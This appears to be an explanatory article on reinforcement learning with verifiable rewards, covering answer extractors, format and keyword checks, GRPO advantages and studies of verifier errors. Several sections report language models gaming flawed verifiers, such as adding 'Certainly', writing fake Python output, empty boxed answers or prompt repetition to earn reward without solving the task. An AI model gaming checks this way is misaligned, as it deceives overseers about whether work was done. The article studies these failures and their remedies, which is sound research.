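# How format rewards, keyword checks and answer-string checks shape what language models learn

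## How a reward check trains a language model

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose answers a computer program can check. The model writes several responses to a question, the program scores each one, and a training algorithm adjusts the model so that responses like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Developers use RLVR mainly for mathematics and programming, where a reference answer or a set of tests can replace a human grader.

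Depending on its design, the scoring program checks the text of a response for a required layout, a particular word, or a string that matches the reference answer. These surface features usually accompany a good response, but a model in training learns whatever raises its score, whether or not anyone meant to teach it.

The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on the training of a family of open language models. The standard method at the time was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a neural network called the reward model learns to predict which responses people prefer. *Tulu 3* kept the objective of RLHF but replaced the reward model with a verification function, which gave 10 points for a correct response and none for any other. A few groups had already trained on answer matching, but only for mathematics. The method became popular in January 2025, when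 the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% after training only on rule-based rewards, equally weighted between accuracy and format. DeepSeek kept neural reward models out of this training because it had seen models learn to exploit them. Rules looked safer and took almost no compute to run. Most open reasoning models now use this approach, according to Gupta and Joshi (2026) in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of what happens when the rules are wrong.

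### One step of training

A training step starts with a prompt, such as a mathematics problem. The model in training, usually called the policy, writes a group of responses to it, called rollouts. The policy picks its words partly at random, so the rollouts differ in correctness, length, layout and notation. A verifier then assigns each rollout a number, the reward, and the algorithm uses these rewards to update the policy's parameters.

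An automatic check is appealing because training involves scoring so many responses. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 responses per question, for a total of about 5.3 million scored responses.

The reward is also very sparse. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), by Pan, Liang and Lin, calls it an outcome-level reward, meaning that every word of the response earns zero until the last, when the whole text receives a single number. A rollout may contain thousands of words of algebra, and that number doesn't show which of them contributed to the result.

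### Extract, normalise, compare

For mathematics, the verifier is usually an answer-string check. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) describes this check as a program that extracts a substring, normalises it and compares it with a reference, and adds that each step is a design decision with its own way of failing.

The verifier's first step is the answer extractor, which finds the final answer in a solution that may contain dozens of numbers. To make the answer easy to find, a common solution is to have the model write it inside `\boxed{}`, a command in the typesetting language LaTeX that draws a frame around its contents. The convention goes back to *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021), which introduced a collection of competition problems whose solutions all mark the final answer this way. In the sample code of NVIDIA's *Equivalence Match*, a guide to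 writing verifiers, the extractor searches for the last `\boxed{` in the response, counts opening and closing braces until they balance, and returns the text between them. If the response has no box, the extractor returns nothing and the reward is 0.

Other verifiers find the answer by searching for a fixed phrase. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) used examples in the prompt to teach the model to close with "The final answer is", then searched for that phrase. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.environments.dapo_math_verifier* contains a verifier for DAPO, a variant of the training algorithm described below. It keeps only the last 300 characters of a response and, by default, reads whatever follows "Answer:". It gives 0 to a response that ends with a correct boxed number but never includes that word, though the box reader in NVIDIA's guide would give the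 same response full marks.

Normalisation removes differences that should not matter. The DAPO verifier keeps only the text after the last equals sign, deletes spaces, articles and the unit words on a hand-written list ("dollars", "mph", "degrees"), and removes commas from whole numbers. This turns "x = 1,200 dollars" into "1200".

The last step is to compare the model's answer with the reference answer. The simplest rule is string equality, which treats "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. Less strict verifiers allow a small numerical tolerance, or use an algebra program that can show that x(x + 1) equals x² + x. In the 2022 paper on quantitative reasoning, adding an algebra program to the comparison raised measured accuracy on the MATH problems by about one percentage point.

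Extraction deserves the most attention here because its failures look exactly like wrong answers. When the AI company Hugging Face replaced the answer checker behind its public model rankings, it listed, in *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify*, responses in which the old checker had found no answer. One concluded that "he has `\boxed{5}` cars". NVIDIA's guide advises programmers to record separately whether the extractor found an answer and whether that answer matched. This helps them debug a verifier, but it doesn't help the policy, which receives the same reward of 0 for either failure.

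### From reward to advantage

The training algorithm in *DeepSeek-R1* is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), where a learned reward model supplied the scores. GRPO does not use the reward directly. It asks how a rollout did relative to the others in its group, and the result is the rollout's advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group of $G$ rollouts. Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. To keep the policy from moving too far at once, training also limits how much a single update can gain from changing a rollout's probability and penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model.

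With rewards of 0 and 1, the formula gives each rewarded rollout an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each of the others $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the fraction of the group that earns the reward. Training therefore strongly raises the probability of rare successes and strongly lowers that of rare failures. If every rollout has the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the group contributes nothing.

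GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout. The step that solved the problem, a redundant remark in the middle and the box at the end are therefore all reinforced or discouraged together. Over many groups, training separates useful habits from accidental ones, because features that appear more often in rewarded rollouts than in unrewarded ones become more common, while the effects on the rest roughly cancel out. *DeepSeekMath* pointed out early on that training algorithms of this kind "fully TRUST" the reward, even though nobody can guarantee that it is always right.

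### Four rollouts

Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 × 6?" and the policy writes four responses. Two give the correct answer, 102, and two give 112. In each pair, one response puts its answer in a box and the other states it in an ordinary sentence. The table gives each response's reward and advantage under three verifiers: a perfect judge of correctness, an accuracy check that reads only the box, and a check that a box is present. *MC-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training with small groups of rollouts, uses the third kind of check as one component of its reward. That component is 1 if the response contains `\boxed{...}`, whatever is inside, and 0 otherwise.

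| Response | Perfect judge | Accuracy check, box only | Format check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, boxed | 1 (+1) | 1 (+1.73) | 1 (+1) |
| Correct, unboxed | 1 (+1) | 0 (−0.58) | 0 (−1) |
| Wrong, boxed | 0 (−1) | 0 (−0.58) | 1 (+1) |
| Wrong, unboxed | 0 (−1) | 0 (−0.58) | 0 (−1) |

Under the accuracy check, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the advantage is +1.73 for the rewarded response and −0.58 for each of the other three. (Some programs compute the standard deviation with $G - 1$ instead of $G$ and get +1.5 and −0.5.) The response that gives the correct answer in an ordinary sentence gets the same negative advantage as the two wrong ones, so training pushes its probability down just as strongly.

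The two correct responses have an average advantage of +0.58, and the two wrong ones average −0.58. The two boxed responses also average +0.58, and the two unboxed ones −0.58. The accuracy check is therefore also a format reward, and in this group it pushes the policy toward boxing the answer as strongly as toward getting it right. Under the pure format check, correct and wrong responses both average zero, so that check pushes the policy only toward the box.

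The pressure on format changes during training. If the policy never uses a box, all four rewards are 0 and it learns nothing, so boxes must first appear by chance or through an instruction in the prompt before the check can reinforce them. Once every response has a box, the accuracy check gives the same rewards as the perfect judge, and the pressure on format disappears. Just before that point, a response without a box can receive a large penalty. In a group of 16 correct answers, 15 of them boxed, the unboxed answer has an advantage of −3.87, while each of the others has +0.26. Dr. GRPO, a variant of the algorithm, omits the division by the standard deviation, which changes the size of these advantages but not their sign.

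In real training runs, a reward for correctness alone can also teach a model to follow a format. In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 32 billion parameters and rewarded only correct answers, which they read from between a pair of tags that the prompt had asked for. The untrained model already used this layout often, and the share of responses that followed it rose quickly early in training. They used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older relative of GRPO, so the effect does not depend on GRPO's group formula. Hu and colleagues concluded that a separate format reward is unnecessary, which follows from their result. They also concluded that a minimal reward "leaves no room for potential reward hacking". This is harder to accept, since their reward for correctness also taught the model to use the tags, though that was harmless because they wanted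 the tags anyway.

Models keep such habits after training. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, gives two responses to the same multiple-choice question about a runner's average speed. The original model ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." After reinforcement learning on mathematics, the model put the letter B in a box. Both answers are right, but a program that checks only boxed answers marks only the second as correct.

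### Errors, side effects and exploits

To describe what goes wrong, we need two scores for each response. The verifier reward is the score the verifier gives, and the oracle reward is the score a perfect judge of the intended task would give. Training raises the verifier reward, but the developer cares about the oracle reward. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tracks the average of each during training. This is possible only on tasks simple enough for a perfect judge to exist.

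A false positive is a wrong response that the verifier rewards, and a false negative is a correct response that it does not reward. In the table, the box-only accuracy check produces one false negative and no false positives, while the format check produces one of each. The false positive rate is the share of wrong responses that the verifier rewards, and the false negative rate is the share of correct responses that it does not reward. The accuracy check misses one of the two correct responses in this group, so its false negative rate is one half.

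Whether a verifier's decision counts as an error depends on what the designer intended. If the goal is to teach the policy to box its answers, rejecting a response that leaves its answer unboxed is not an error. If the designer wants sound reasoning rather than just a right final number, then, as Gupta and Joshi note, a correct answer reached through faulty steps is a false positive, and every verifier that checks only the answer will produce some.

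A reward check gives an unintended training signal when it favours a feature that nobody meant to favour, even if the policy does not change in response. Reward hacking occurs only when the policy exploits a loophole to collect high rewards without solving the intended task.

The example with four rollouts can produce either outcome. Suppose the policy learns only to box every answer. Under the accuracy check, its average verifier reward rises from 0.25 to 0.5, while its oracle reward stays at 0.5. The policy's arithmetic has not improved, but every rewarded response is correct, so it would be odd to call this hacking. Under the format check, the same change raises the verifier reward to 1.0, even though half of the answers are wrong. A policy could earn the same reward by skipping the problem and writing an empty box, which is reward hacking in the full sense.

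In an experiment on sums of decimal numbers, Egashira and colleagues produced a side effect without an exploit. Their verifier rejected correct answers in responses that used `\[`, which opens a displayed formula in LaTeX. Models often adopt this notation when they train on the task with an accurate verifier. The notation is harmless, and avoiding it earns no credit for a wrong answer, but the model stopped using it. It then learned the arithmetic, later than it would have with an accurate verifier but to a similar final level.

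## Which verifier errors a model learns from

The verifier that rejected `\[` made the same mistake every time, and the model learned to avoid that notation. If the verifier had instead rejected one correct answer in five at random, changing notation would not have helped. Egashira and colleagues built their study on this difference between systematic and random errors. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct, and systematic if it also depends on another property of the question or response, such as a layout, a keyword or a language. A trigger is the feature of a response that causes a systematic error.

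When verifier errors are random, the false positive and false negative rates stay constant throughout training. These rates can change when the errors are systematic, because the policy may learn to produce the outputs that trigger them more or less often. An error rate measured before training can then be a poor estimate of the rate at the end.

### Random errors weaken the signal

Let $\rho^+$ be the false positive rate and $\rho^-$ the false negative rate. On average, a correct response earns $1-\rho^-$ and a wrong one earns $\rho^+$. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so anything that correct and wrong responses earn alike cancels out and only the difference between them can teach the policy:

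$$J = (1-\rho^-) - \rho^+ = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

Statisticians call this quantity Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that decides by coin toss, and negative for one that is more likely to reward a wrong answer than a correct one.

Suppose the false positive rate is 0.2 and the false negative rate is 0.1, so that $J = 0.7$, and half the responses in a large group are correct. Correct responses receive an average reward of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.2, so the group mean is 0.55. A correct response is therefore 0.35 above the mean on average, compared with 0.5 under a perfect verifier. The signal has the same direction as it would with a perfect verifier, but 0.7 times the size.

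GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the same errors reduce the advantage of correct responses over wrong ones more on questions the model rarely gets right. When half the group is correct, the errors barely change the standard deviation. When only a tenth is correct, they raise it from 0.30 to 0.44, and the average advantage of a correct response over a wrong one drops from 3.33 to 1.58.

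Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turned this into an equation for the course of training. If $p$ is the probability of a wrong answer, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ the standard deviation of the rewards, then

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Every factor except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ determines the direction of learning. If $J$ is positive, the share of wrong answers shrinks toward zero. If $J$ is zero, the policy drifts, and if it is negative, wrong answers increase until they dominate. The size of $J$ affects only the speed, so random errors that leave $J$ positive slow learning without changing its outcome. At $J = 0.5$, training needs roughly twice as many steps as at $J = 1$. The equation assumes small updates and a model that sometimes gets the question right before training.

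Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, on about 10,000 Python problems. They ran each program the model wrote against a test suite, then randomly flipped the pass-or-fail verdicts at chosen rates. Before this training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems.

| $J$ | False positive rate | False negative rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
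| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

The direction of learning changes at zero, as predicted. The claim about the final outcome is less certain, because training stopped after 1,410 steps, while the noisy runs were still behind. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found a similar ranking of rewards on newly generated arithmetic problems, which the model could not have memorized. Correct rewards steadily improved performance, random rewards made training unstable, and inverted rewards made performance collapse.

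The two rows with $J = 0.3$ differ by more than a point, so false positives did more harm here than false negatives. Rad and colleagues connect this with the convergence rates they derived for late training, but those rates favour the verifier without false negatives, which did worse. The factor $\sigma(p)$ is a better explanation. On a problem the model usually fails, a verifier with many false negatives gives few rewards, so $\sigma$ is small and each reward produces a large advantage. A verifier with many false positives rewards most of the group, so the rare correct answer gets only a small advantage. If this is right, false negatives should do more harm than false positives on a task where most answers are correct.

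Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested how much random reward error a model can tolerate in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems with PPO and reversed the reward for every response to a randomly chosen share of the questions. With 40% of the questions reversed, $J$ is only 0.2, yet accuracy on MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems, still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with a peak of 75.85% with clean rewards. At 50%, where $J$ is zero, training failed. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B tolerated much less error. Its accuracy fell to 0 with 30% of the questions reversed, although $J$ was still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. Lv and colleagues attribute the difference to reasoning ability. They argue that a capable model's wrong answers often contain useful steps, so rewarding them does less damage.

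Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for whole questions because they expected flips of single responses to do little harm. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found the opposite when they trained Qwen3-8B on short Python tasks with a 10% error rate. The best average score on the unit tests was 0.900 with clean rewards, 0.891 when the errors reversed whole groups, and 0.864 when they hit single responses, though the last figure comes from only two runs. Reversing a whole group turns every advantage into its negative, so with error rate $e$ the average signal is $(1-e) - e = 1-2e$ times the clean one, or 0.8 here. If all eight responses in a group are correct, reversing their rewards leaves them equal, so the group still has no effect. If an error hits just one of the eight, that response receives an advantage of −2.65 even though it is correct.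 These errors average out over many groups, but they make the updates noisier.

Whether random errors lower final accuracy also depends on the KL penalty, which penalizes the model for drifting from its reference copy. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) proved in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that under this penalty, random errors lower the final accuracy however long training lasts. The errors weaken the pull of the reward but not the pull of the penalty, so the two balance at a lower accuracy. Rad and colleagues derived the same kind of balance point, but they had switched the penalty off in their experiments. "Rate, not fate" therefore applies to training without the penalty. Gupta and Joshi report that in the experiments of El Mansouri and colleagues, random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. Part of that loss may come from the training setup,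 which lacked the usual limit on the size of an update.

### Systematic errors on decimal sums

Egashira and colleagues trained two open base models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo3-7B, on sums from a problem generator called Reasoning Gym. Each sum had three to six decimal numbers, as in 481.869 + 519.413 + 776.7711 − 734.133. Training ran for up to 500 steps, each with 64 new questions and four rollouts per question. A program computed the true answer, and the researchers added a rule that made the verifier err in a known way.

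They sorted the runs by how the oracle reward changed during training. In an ideal run, both error rates stay near zero. In a delayed run, the oracle reward rises later than in an ideal run but ends at a similar level. In a plateau, it rises and then settles well below that level. In a collapse, it eventually falls, often to almost zero. The table gives pass@1, the share of 500 new questions that a model answers correctly in a single attempt, averaged over 16 attempts.

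| Verifier | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% | |
| Accurate | 85.6% | 93.5% | Ideal |
| Randomly accepts 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Randomly rejects 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects responses with `\[` | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
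| Accepts any response with "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any response with "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

With random false negatives, OLMo was still 13.5 points below the clean run after all 500 steps, so "delay" understates the effect. Although $J$ is 0.5 for both kinds of random error, OLMo lost more to false negatives than to false positives, the reverse of what Rad and colleagues saw. This fits the explanation based on $\sigma$, since OLMo came to solve most of the sums, while the code model never solved more than about a fifth of its problems. The explanation remains tentative because Qwen lost slightly more to false positives, by less than two points.

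Even an extreme systematic false negative only delayed learning. In one run, the verifier rejected every response that a language-detection program classified as English, so at first nearly every correct answer went unrewarded. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. OLMo instead filled its responses with repetitive English words, which the program failed to recognize as English. Both models could learn because there was still a way to give a correct answer that the verifier would accept. Egashira and colleagues point out that if a verifier rejects every answer to some class of questions, the policy cannot learn from those questions.

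Systematic false positives did more damage. One verifier accepted any answer within 10% of the truth. For the sum above, whose correct answer is 1,043.9201, it accepted everything from about 940 to 1,148. Both models soon learned to give answers within the accepted range. By about step 50 the false positive rate was close to 1 and almost every rollout earned the full reward, so the advantages were almost all zero. With almost no training signal left, the models never learned to get the last digits right.

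Egashira and colleagues then kept only the half of the accepted range above the truth, or only the half below. This verifier makes fewer mistakes, but the results were worse, especially for OLMo. The researchers suggest that a one-sided range pushes the model to overestimate or underestimate. For example, a model whose answers are centered on the truth, with small errors, will usually land inside a symmetric range. If the range lies entirely above the truth, half of those near misses fall outside it, so overestimating earns the reward more reliably.

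Some systematic errors are hard to exploit. When the verifier accepted wrong answers in responses of a certain length, the false positive rate mostly stayed below 0.3 and the errors only delayed training. The exception was a range around 300, which the models could easily find by chance because their average response length was close to that even under an accurate verifier.

### The habit behind the word

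The "Certainly" and "python" verifiers each accepted every correct answer, plus any response that contained the verifier's word. Neither word is related to decimal sums, and a model could add either one to a careful solution without harm. Yet one verifier led to a plateau and the other to a collapse.

Under the "Certainly" verifier, the model began its responses with "Certainly! Let's solve the arithmetic problem step by step" and then worked through the sum as usual. Once every response began this way, they all earned the reward and the arithmetic stopped improving. Some of the rise to 64.3% may not be new skill, because the untrained Qwen model already scores 53.3% with less random sampling.

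Under the "python" verifier, the models began to write the calculation as a short Python program. They could not run the program, so they invented its output and boxed the number from that output. In one example, the correct answer is 79.637 and the response gives −33.0534.

Training acts on whole responses, so it reinforces whatever usually comes with the rewarded word. "Certainly" usually precedes a worked solution, and "python" usually precedes code. Early in training, only about one response in five earned its reward through correct arithmetic, while every response with code earned it automatically. Code therefore displaced written arithmetic. Once all the responses contained code, they all received the same reward, so training could not bring the arithmetic back. Rewarding "python" helped a different model, which was already more accurate when it reasoned in code, so the word itself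 does not cause the harm.

The collapse also shows a limit of Youden's index. The "python" verifier never rejected a correct answer, so its false negative rate was 0 and $J$ equaled 1 minus the false positive rate, which cannot be negative. By the rule for random errors, accuracy might have stalled but should not have dropped. That rule assumes that all wrong responses are equally likely to be rewarded. Here the verifier rewarded one particular kind of wrong response, and the policy learned to produce it more often.

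To tell harmful triggers from milder ones, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger $t$:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i \in S_t} A^*_i$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of responses that contain the trigger, and $A^*_i$ is the advantage response $i$ would receive from a perfect verifier. A positive value means responses with the trigger are better than average at the real task.

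Suppose the policy writes four responses to one arithmetic problem, and only the first is correct. The table shows the reward and advantage for each response under three verifiers.

| Response | Accurate verifier | Also accepts "Certainly" | Also accepts "python" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with "Certainly" | 1 (+1.73) | 1 (+1) | 1 (+1) |
| Wrong, with "Certainly" | 0 (−0.58) | 1 (+1) | 0 (−1) |
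| Wrong, with "python" | 0 (−0.58) | 0 (−1) | 1 (+1) |
| Wrong, with neither word | 0 (−0.58) | 0 (−1) | 0 (−1) |

The conditional advantage uses only the accurate verifier's column. For "Certainly" it is (1.73 − 0.58) / 2 = +0.58, and for "python" it is −0.58. Both flawed verifiers reward one of the three wrong responses, so they have the same false positive rate and the same $J$. The "Certainly" verifier promotes a style whose responses are correct half the time in this group. The "python" verifier also promotes the correct response, but it equally promotes a style whose responses are never correct.

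Egashira and colleagues tested the measure on OLMo with three-word phrases, because single words had given less consistent results. They sampled 9,216 responses from the untrained model and kept phrases that occurred in 5% to 15% of them. They then trained a separate model for each of 51 phrases, 29 with a positive conditional advantage and 22 with a negative one.

| Phrase that the verifier accepted | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final oracle reward |
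|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to a plateau whether they were common or rare. For example, correct solutions to a sum often contain "add the first", so the phrase and correct arithmetic became more common together until every response contained the phrase and the learning signal vanished.

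For phrases with a negative conditional advantage, the outcome depended on how often the phrase initially occurred. The model rewarded for "Reason step by", which comes from the prompt, ended up repeating the prompt over and over without ever giving an answer. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage but initially occurred half as often, and the model rewarded for it learned arithmetic about as well as with an accurate verifier.

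The rare phrase faded because the verifier also rewarded correct answers. If the phrases are spread evenly over the questions, about 22% of groups of four rollouts contain "let me verify" and about 42% contain "reason step by". In groups without the phrase, only correct responses earn a reward. Training on those groups strengthens habits that lead to correct answers, and correct responses tend not to contain a phrase with a negative conditional advantage, so the phrase becomes rarer still. Eventually the policy hardly ever writes it, and the flaw in the verifier no longer matters. A common phrase earns too many rewards early on for this to happen.

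Both quantities depend on the model as much as on the verifier. When Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiments with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, the "python" verifier did no harm because the model never wrote the word. With the 10% tolerance, this model collapsed, whereas the base models had plateaued.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derived a related condition that does not refer to any particular trigger. It concerns $q$, the share of verifier-accepted responses that are wrong. They show that $q$ grows when the sum of two terms is positive. The first term measures whether updates that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct responses. It can be positive or negative, and it plays much the same role as the conditional advantage. The second term is never negative and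 is proportional to $q$, so it adds more to the sum when accepted errors are already common. In simulations, correctness improved when $q$ started at 0.1, improved and then declined when it started at 0.3, and declined throughout when it started at 0.5.

Moya and colleagues also tried a language model, Qwen2-0.5B, on a task of replacing digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which only those two digits were correct. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the responses, but only 2.2% were correct. The collapse therefore also occurs on a second task, but the experiment doesn't show whether a model would discover a shortcut for itself. The shortcut was common from the start, because the model had first been fine-tuned on examples of which 30% were wrong answers that the verifier accepts.

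### Occasional access to a perfect verifier

Moya and colleagues prove that if a verifier never rejects a correct answer, a developer who trains with it cannot use the training record alone to identify the wrong answers it accepted. The prompts, responses, rewards and gradients would be exactly the same if every accepted response were correct, so telling the two cases apart requires information from outside the record.

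Egashira and colleagues replaced the flawed verifier with a perfect one at regular intervals. Using the perfect verifier at every tenth step turned the plateaus under "Certainly" and the 10% tolerance into something close to a delay in learning. Under "python", the model still collapsed, though a little more slowly. Using the perfect verifier at every second step prevented that collapse.

In most of these runs, the model kept writing the trigger, and the flawed verifier's false positive rate still rose to 1. But the model also learned to solve the sum. Once it did both, the flawed verifier rewarded every response equally, so training steps that used it had almost no effect and only the perfect verifier guided the training. A developer who looked only at accuracy would see that the remedy had fixed the arithmetic but miss that the model still wrote the trigger.

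Moya and colleagues used outside information more selectively. They labelled a random quarter of the accepted responses as correct or wrong and adjusted each update to make the known errors less likely. In the digit task, this raised correctness from 2.2% to 95.2%.

### Pattern and rate across 58 studies

Egashira and colleagues conclude that the pattern of a verifier's errors matters more than their overall rate. Gupta and Joshi largely agree, based on the 58 studies in their survey. In their summary, the structure of the errors determines what kind of outcome training has, and the rate determines how harmful that outcome is. Random errors mostly slow learning. False positives that the policy can learn to trigger cause plateaus or collapse, sometimes even when they are rare at first. Systematic errors that it cannot trigger gradually lower accuracy or do limited harm. Verifiers with natural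 flaws seem to follow the same pattern. A judge model that accepted stock opening phrases caused a collapse, while leaky unit tests left accuracy unchanged.

Some papers conclude that an imperfect verifier is good enough, while another concludes that noisy data is destructive. This apparent conflict arises because they studied different kinds of error. The papers that found noise tolerable used random flips, whereas the other used wrong reference answers taken from the model's own mistakes, which reward the errors the model tends to make.

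The rate of verifier errors still matters, not only their pattern. Gupta and Joshi report that with those wrong reference answers, the loss grew from 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong to 9.8 points when all of them were. In another of their studies, judge models that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse than before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

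A further experiment by Egashira and colleagues shows that how often a trigger works can change the kind of outcome. They kept the "python" trigger but let it work only some of the time. When it worked in 80% of cases, learning was slow but did not fully collapse, and Qwen's accuracy fell at first and then recovered. At 50%, the models did not exploit the trigger, and training was close to ideal. Once a model solves more than half of the sums, doing the arithmetic brings more reward on average than a trigger that works half the time. The outcome depends on how much reward the trigger brings compared with doing the task, and that depends on the pattern, the rate and the model's ability together.

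The survey is also a weaker test of the claim than the number 58 suggests. Gupta and Joshi took the distinction between random and systematic errors from Egashira and colleagues and sorted the other studies by it after the results were known. They call a false positive exploitable if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it, and the clearest sign that a policy can do this is that it did so during training. A stronger test would be to classify a verifier's errors before training and predict the result, as the experiment with three-word phrases did on a small scale. The evidence is narrow too, because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model and several central results rest on a single run.

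The controlled evidence comes almost entirely from one arithmetic task. Egashira and colleagues repeated the main runs with three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, and the pattern held each time. But they wrote every trigger by hand, and most runs had one flaw at a time, whereas a real verifier may have several that interact. They began to test this by combining the verifier that rejects English with the one that accepts "Certainly", so that an English response containing "Certainly" earned nothing. Qwen switched to Chinese, stopped writing "Certainly", and then learned the arithmetic. OLMo collapsed completely under the same verifier.

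## Rewards for output format

The "Certainly" and "python" verifiers still rewarded every correct answer. A pure format reward ignores correctness and scores only the layout of a response $y$:

$$R_f(y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y \text{ has the required layout} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

As a test of correctness, this reward has a Youden's index of

$$J = P(\text{layout} \mid \text{correct}) - P(\text{layout} \mid \text{wrong})$$

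$J$ is positive if correct responses have the layout more often than wrong ones, and negative if the model mostly produces the layout when it skips the work. $J$ changes during training and reaches 0 once every response has the layout.

A format reward can affect a model in three ways. It can teach the model to write answers the checker can read, so that correct answers are counted. It can bring out an ability the model already has, for example by teaching a base model, which has only learned to continue text, to finish a solution and stop. Or it can teach the model only the layout instead of how to do the task. The format score rises in all three cases, so telling them apart requires a measure of accuracy that doesn't depend on the layout. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives an example of the first. After GRPO training on grade-school word problems, accuracy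 on MATH-500 rose by 13 points under a strict reading that depends on the format, but by only 3 points under a lenient one.

A model can also lose the expected answer format during training. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained with GRPO on legal questions. The share of its responses with an answer in the expected format fell from 90.0% to 10.9%, and its accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%. Among the responses that did have an answer in that format, accuracy rose from 55.6% to 65.7%, so the missing answers account for the entire drop. This is weak evidence that the model kept its ability, because only about 35 responses still had such an answer after training. Its responses had also grown almost to the 256-token limit, so some may have been cut off before they reached an answer.

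### What a tag checker accepts

Many reasoning models write a response in two parts, with one pair of tags around the reasoning and another around the answer. A few lines of Python can check this layout. The four names in capitals stand for the opening and closing tags:

```python
def format_reward(text):
    tags = [THINK_OPEN, THINK_CLOSE, ANSWER_OPEN, ANSWER_CLOSE]
    if any(text.count(tag) != 1 for tag in tags):
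        return 0
    places = [text.index(tag) for tag in tags]
    return 1 if places == sorted(places) else 0
```

The function returns 1 if each tag appears exactly once and in the right order. For the question "What is 17 × 6?", all of these responses earn the full reward:

| Between the reasoning tags | Between the answer tags | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 × 6 + 7 × 6 = 60 + 42 = 102 | 102 | 1 |
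| (nothing) | 112 | 1 |
| reasoning process here | answer here | 1 |
| What is 17 × 6? | 96 | 1 |
| Let me think. | It could be 96, 102 or 112. | 1 |

Only the first response does the task. A rule requiring text in both parts would exclude the second response but none of the others.

### DeepSeek's tags and the stricter rules of 2025

The two-part layout spread with *DeepSeek-R1*. The prompt for DeepSeek-R1-Zero told the model to put its reasoning and its answer between separate pairs of tags, and the format term rewarded it for enclosing the reasoning. DeepSeek wanted the reasoning marked off so that people could interpret and analyse it. The reasoning tags served human readers more than the checker, because the accuracy term had its own layout requirement, such as a box around the answer to a mathematics problem. DeepSeek set no rules for the content of the reasoning because it wanted to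 observe how reasoning developed without them.

DeepSeek weighted the format and accuracy rewards equally, so a correctly formatted wrong answer gets half the maximum reward if each term runs from 0 to 1. *LMM-R1* (2025), which trained a small model on text and images, instead used a total reward of $\alpha R_f + R_a$, where $R_f$ is the format reward, $R_a$ is the accuracy reward, and $\alpha$ is an adjustable weight.

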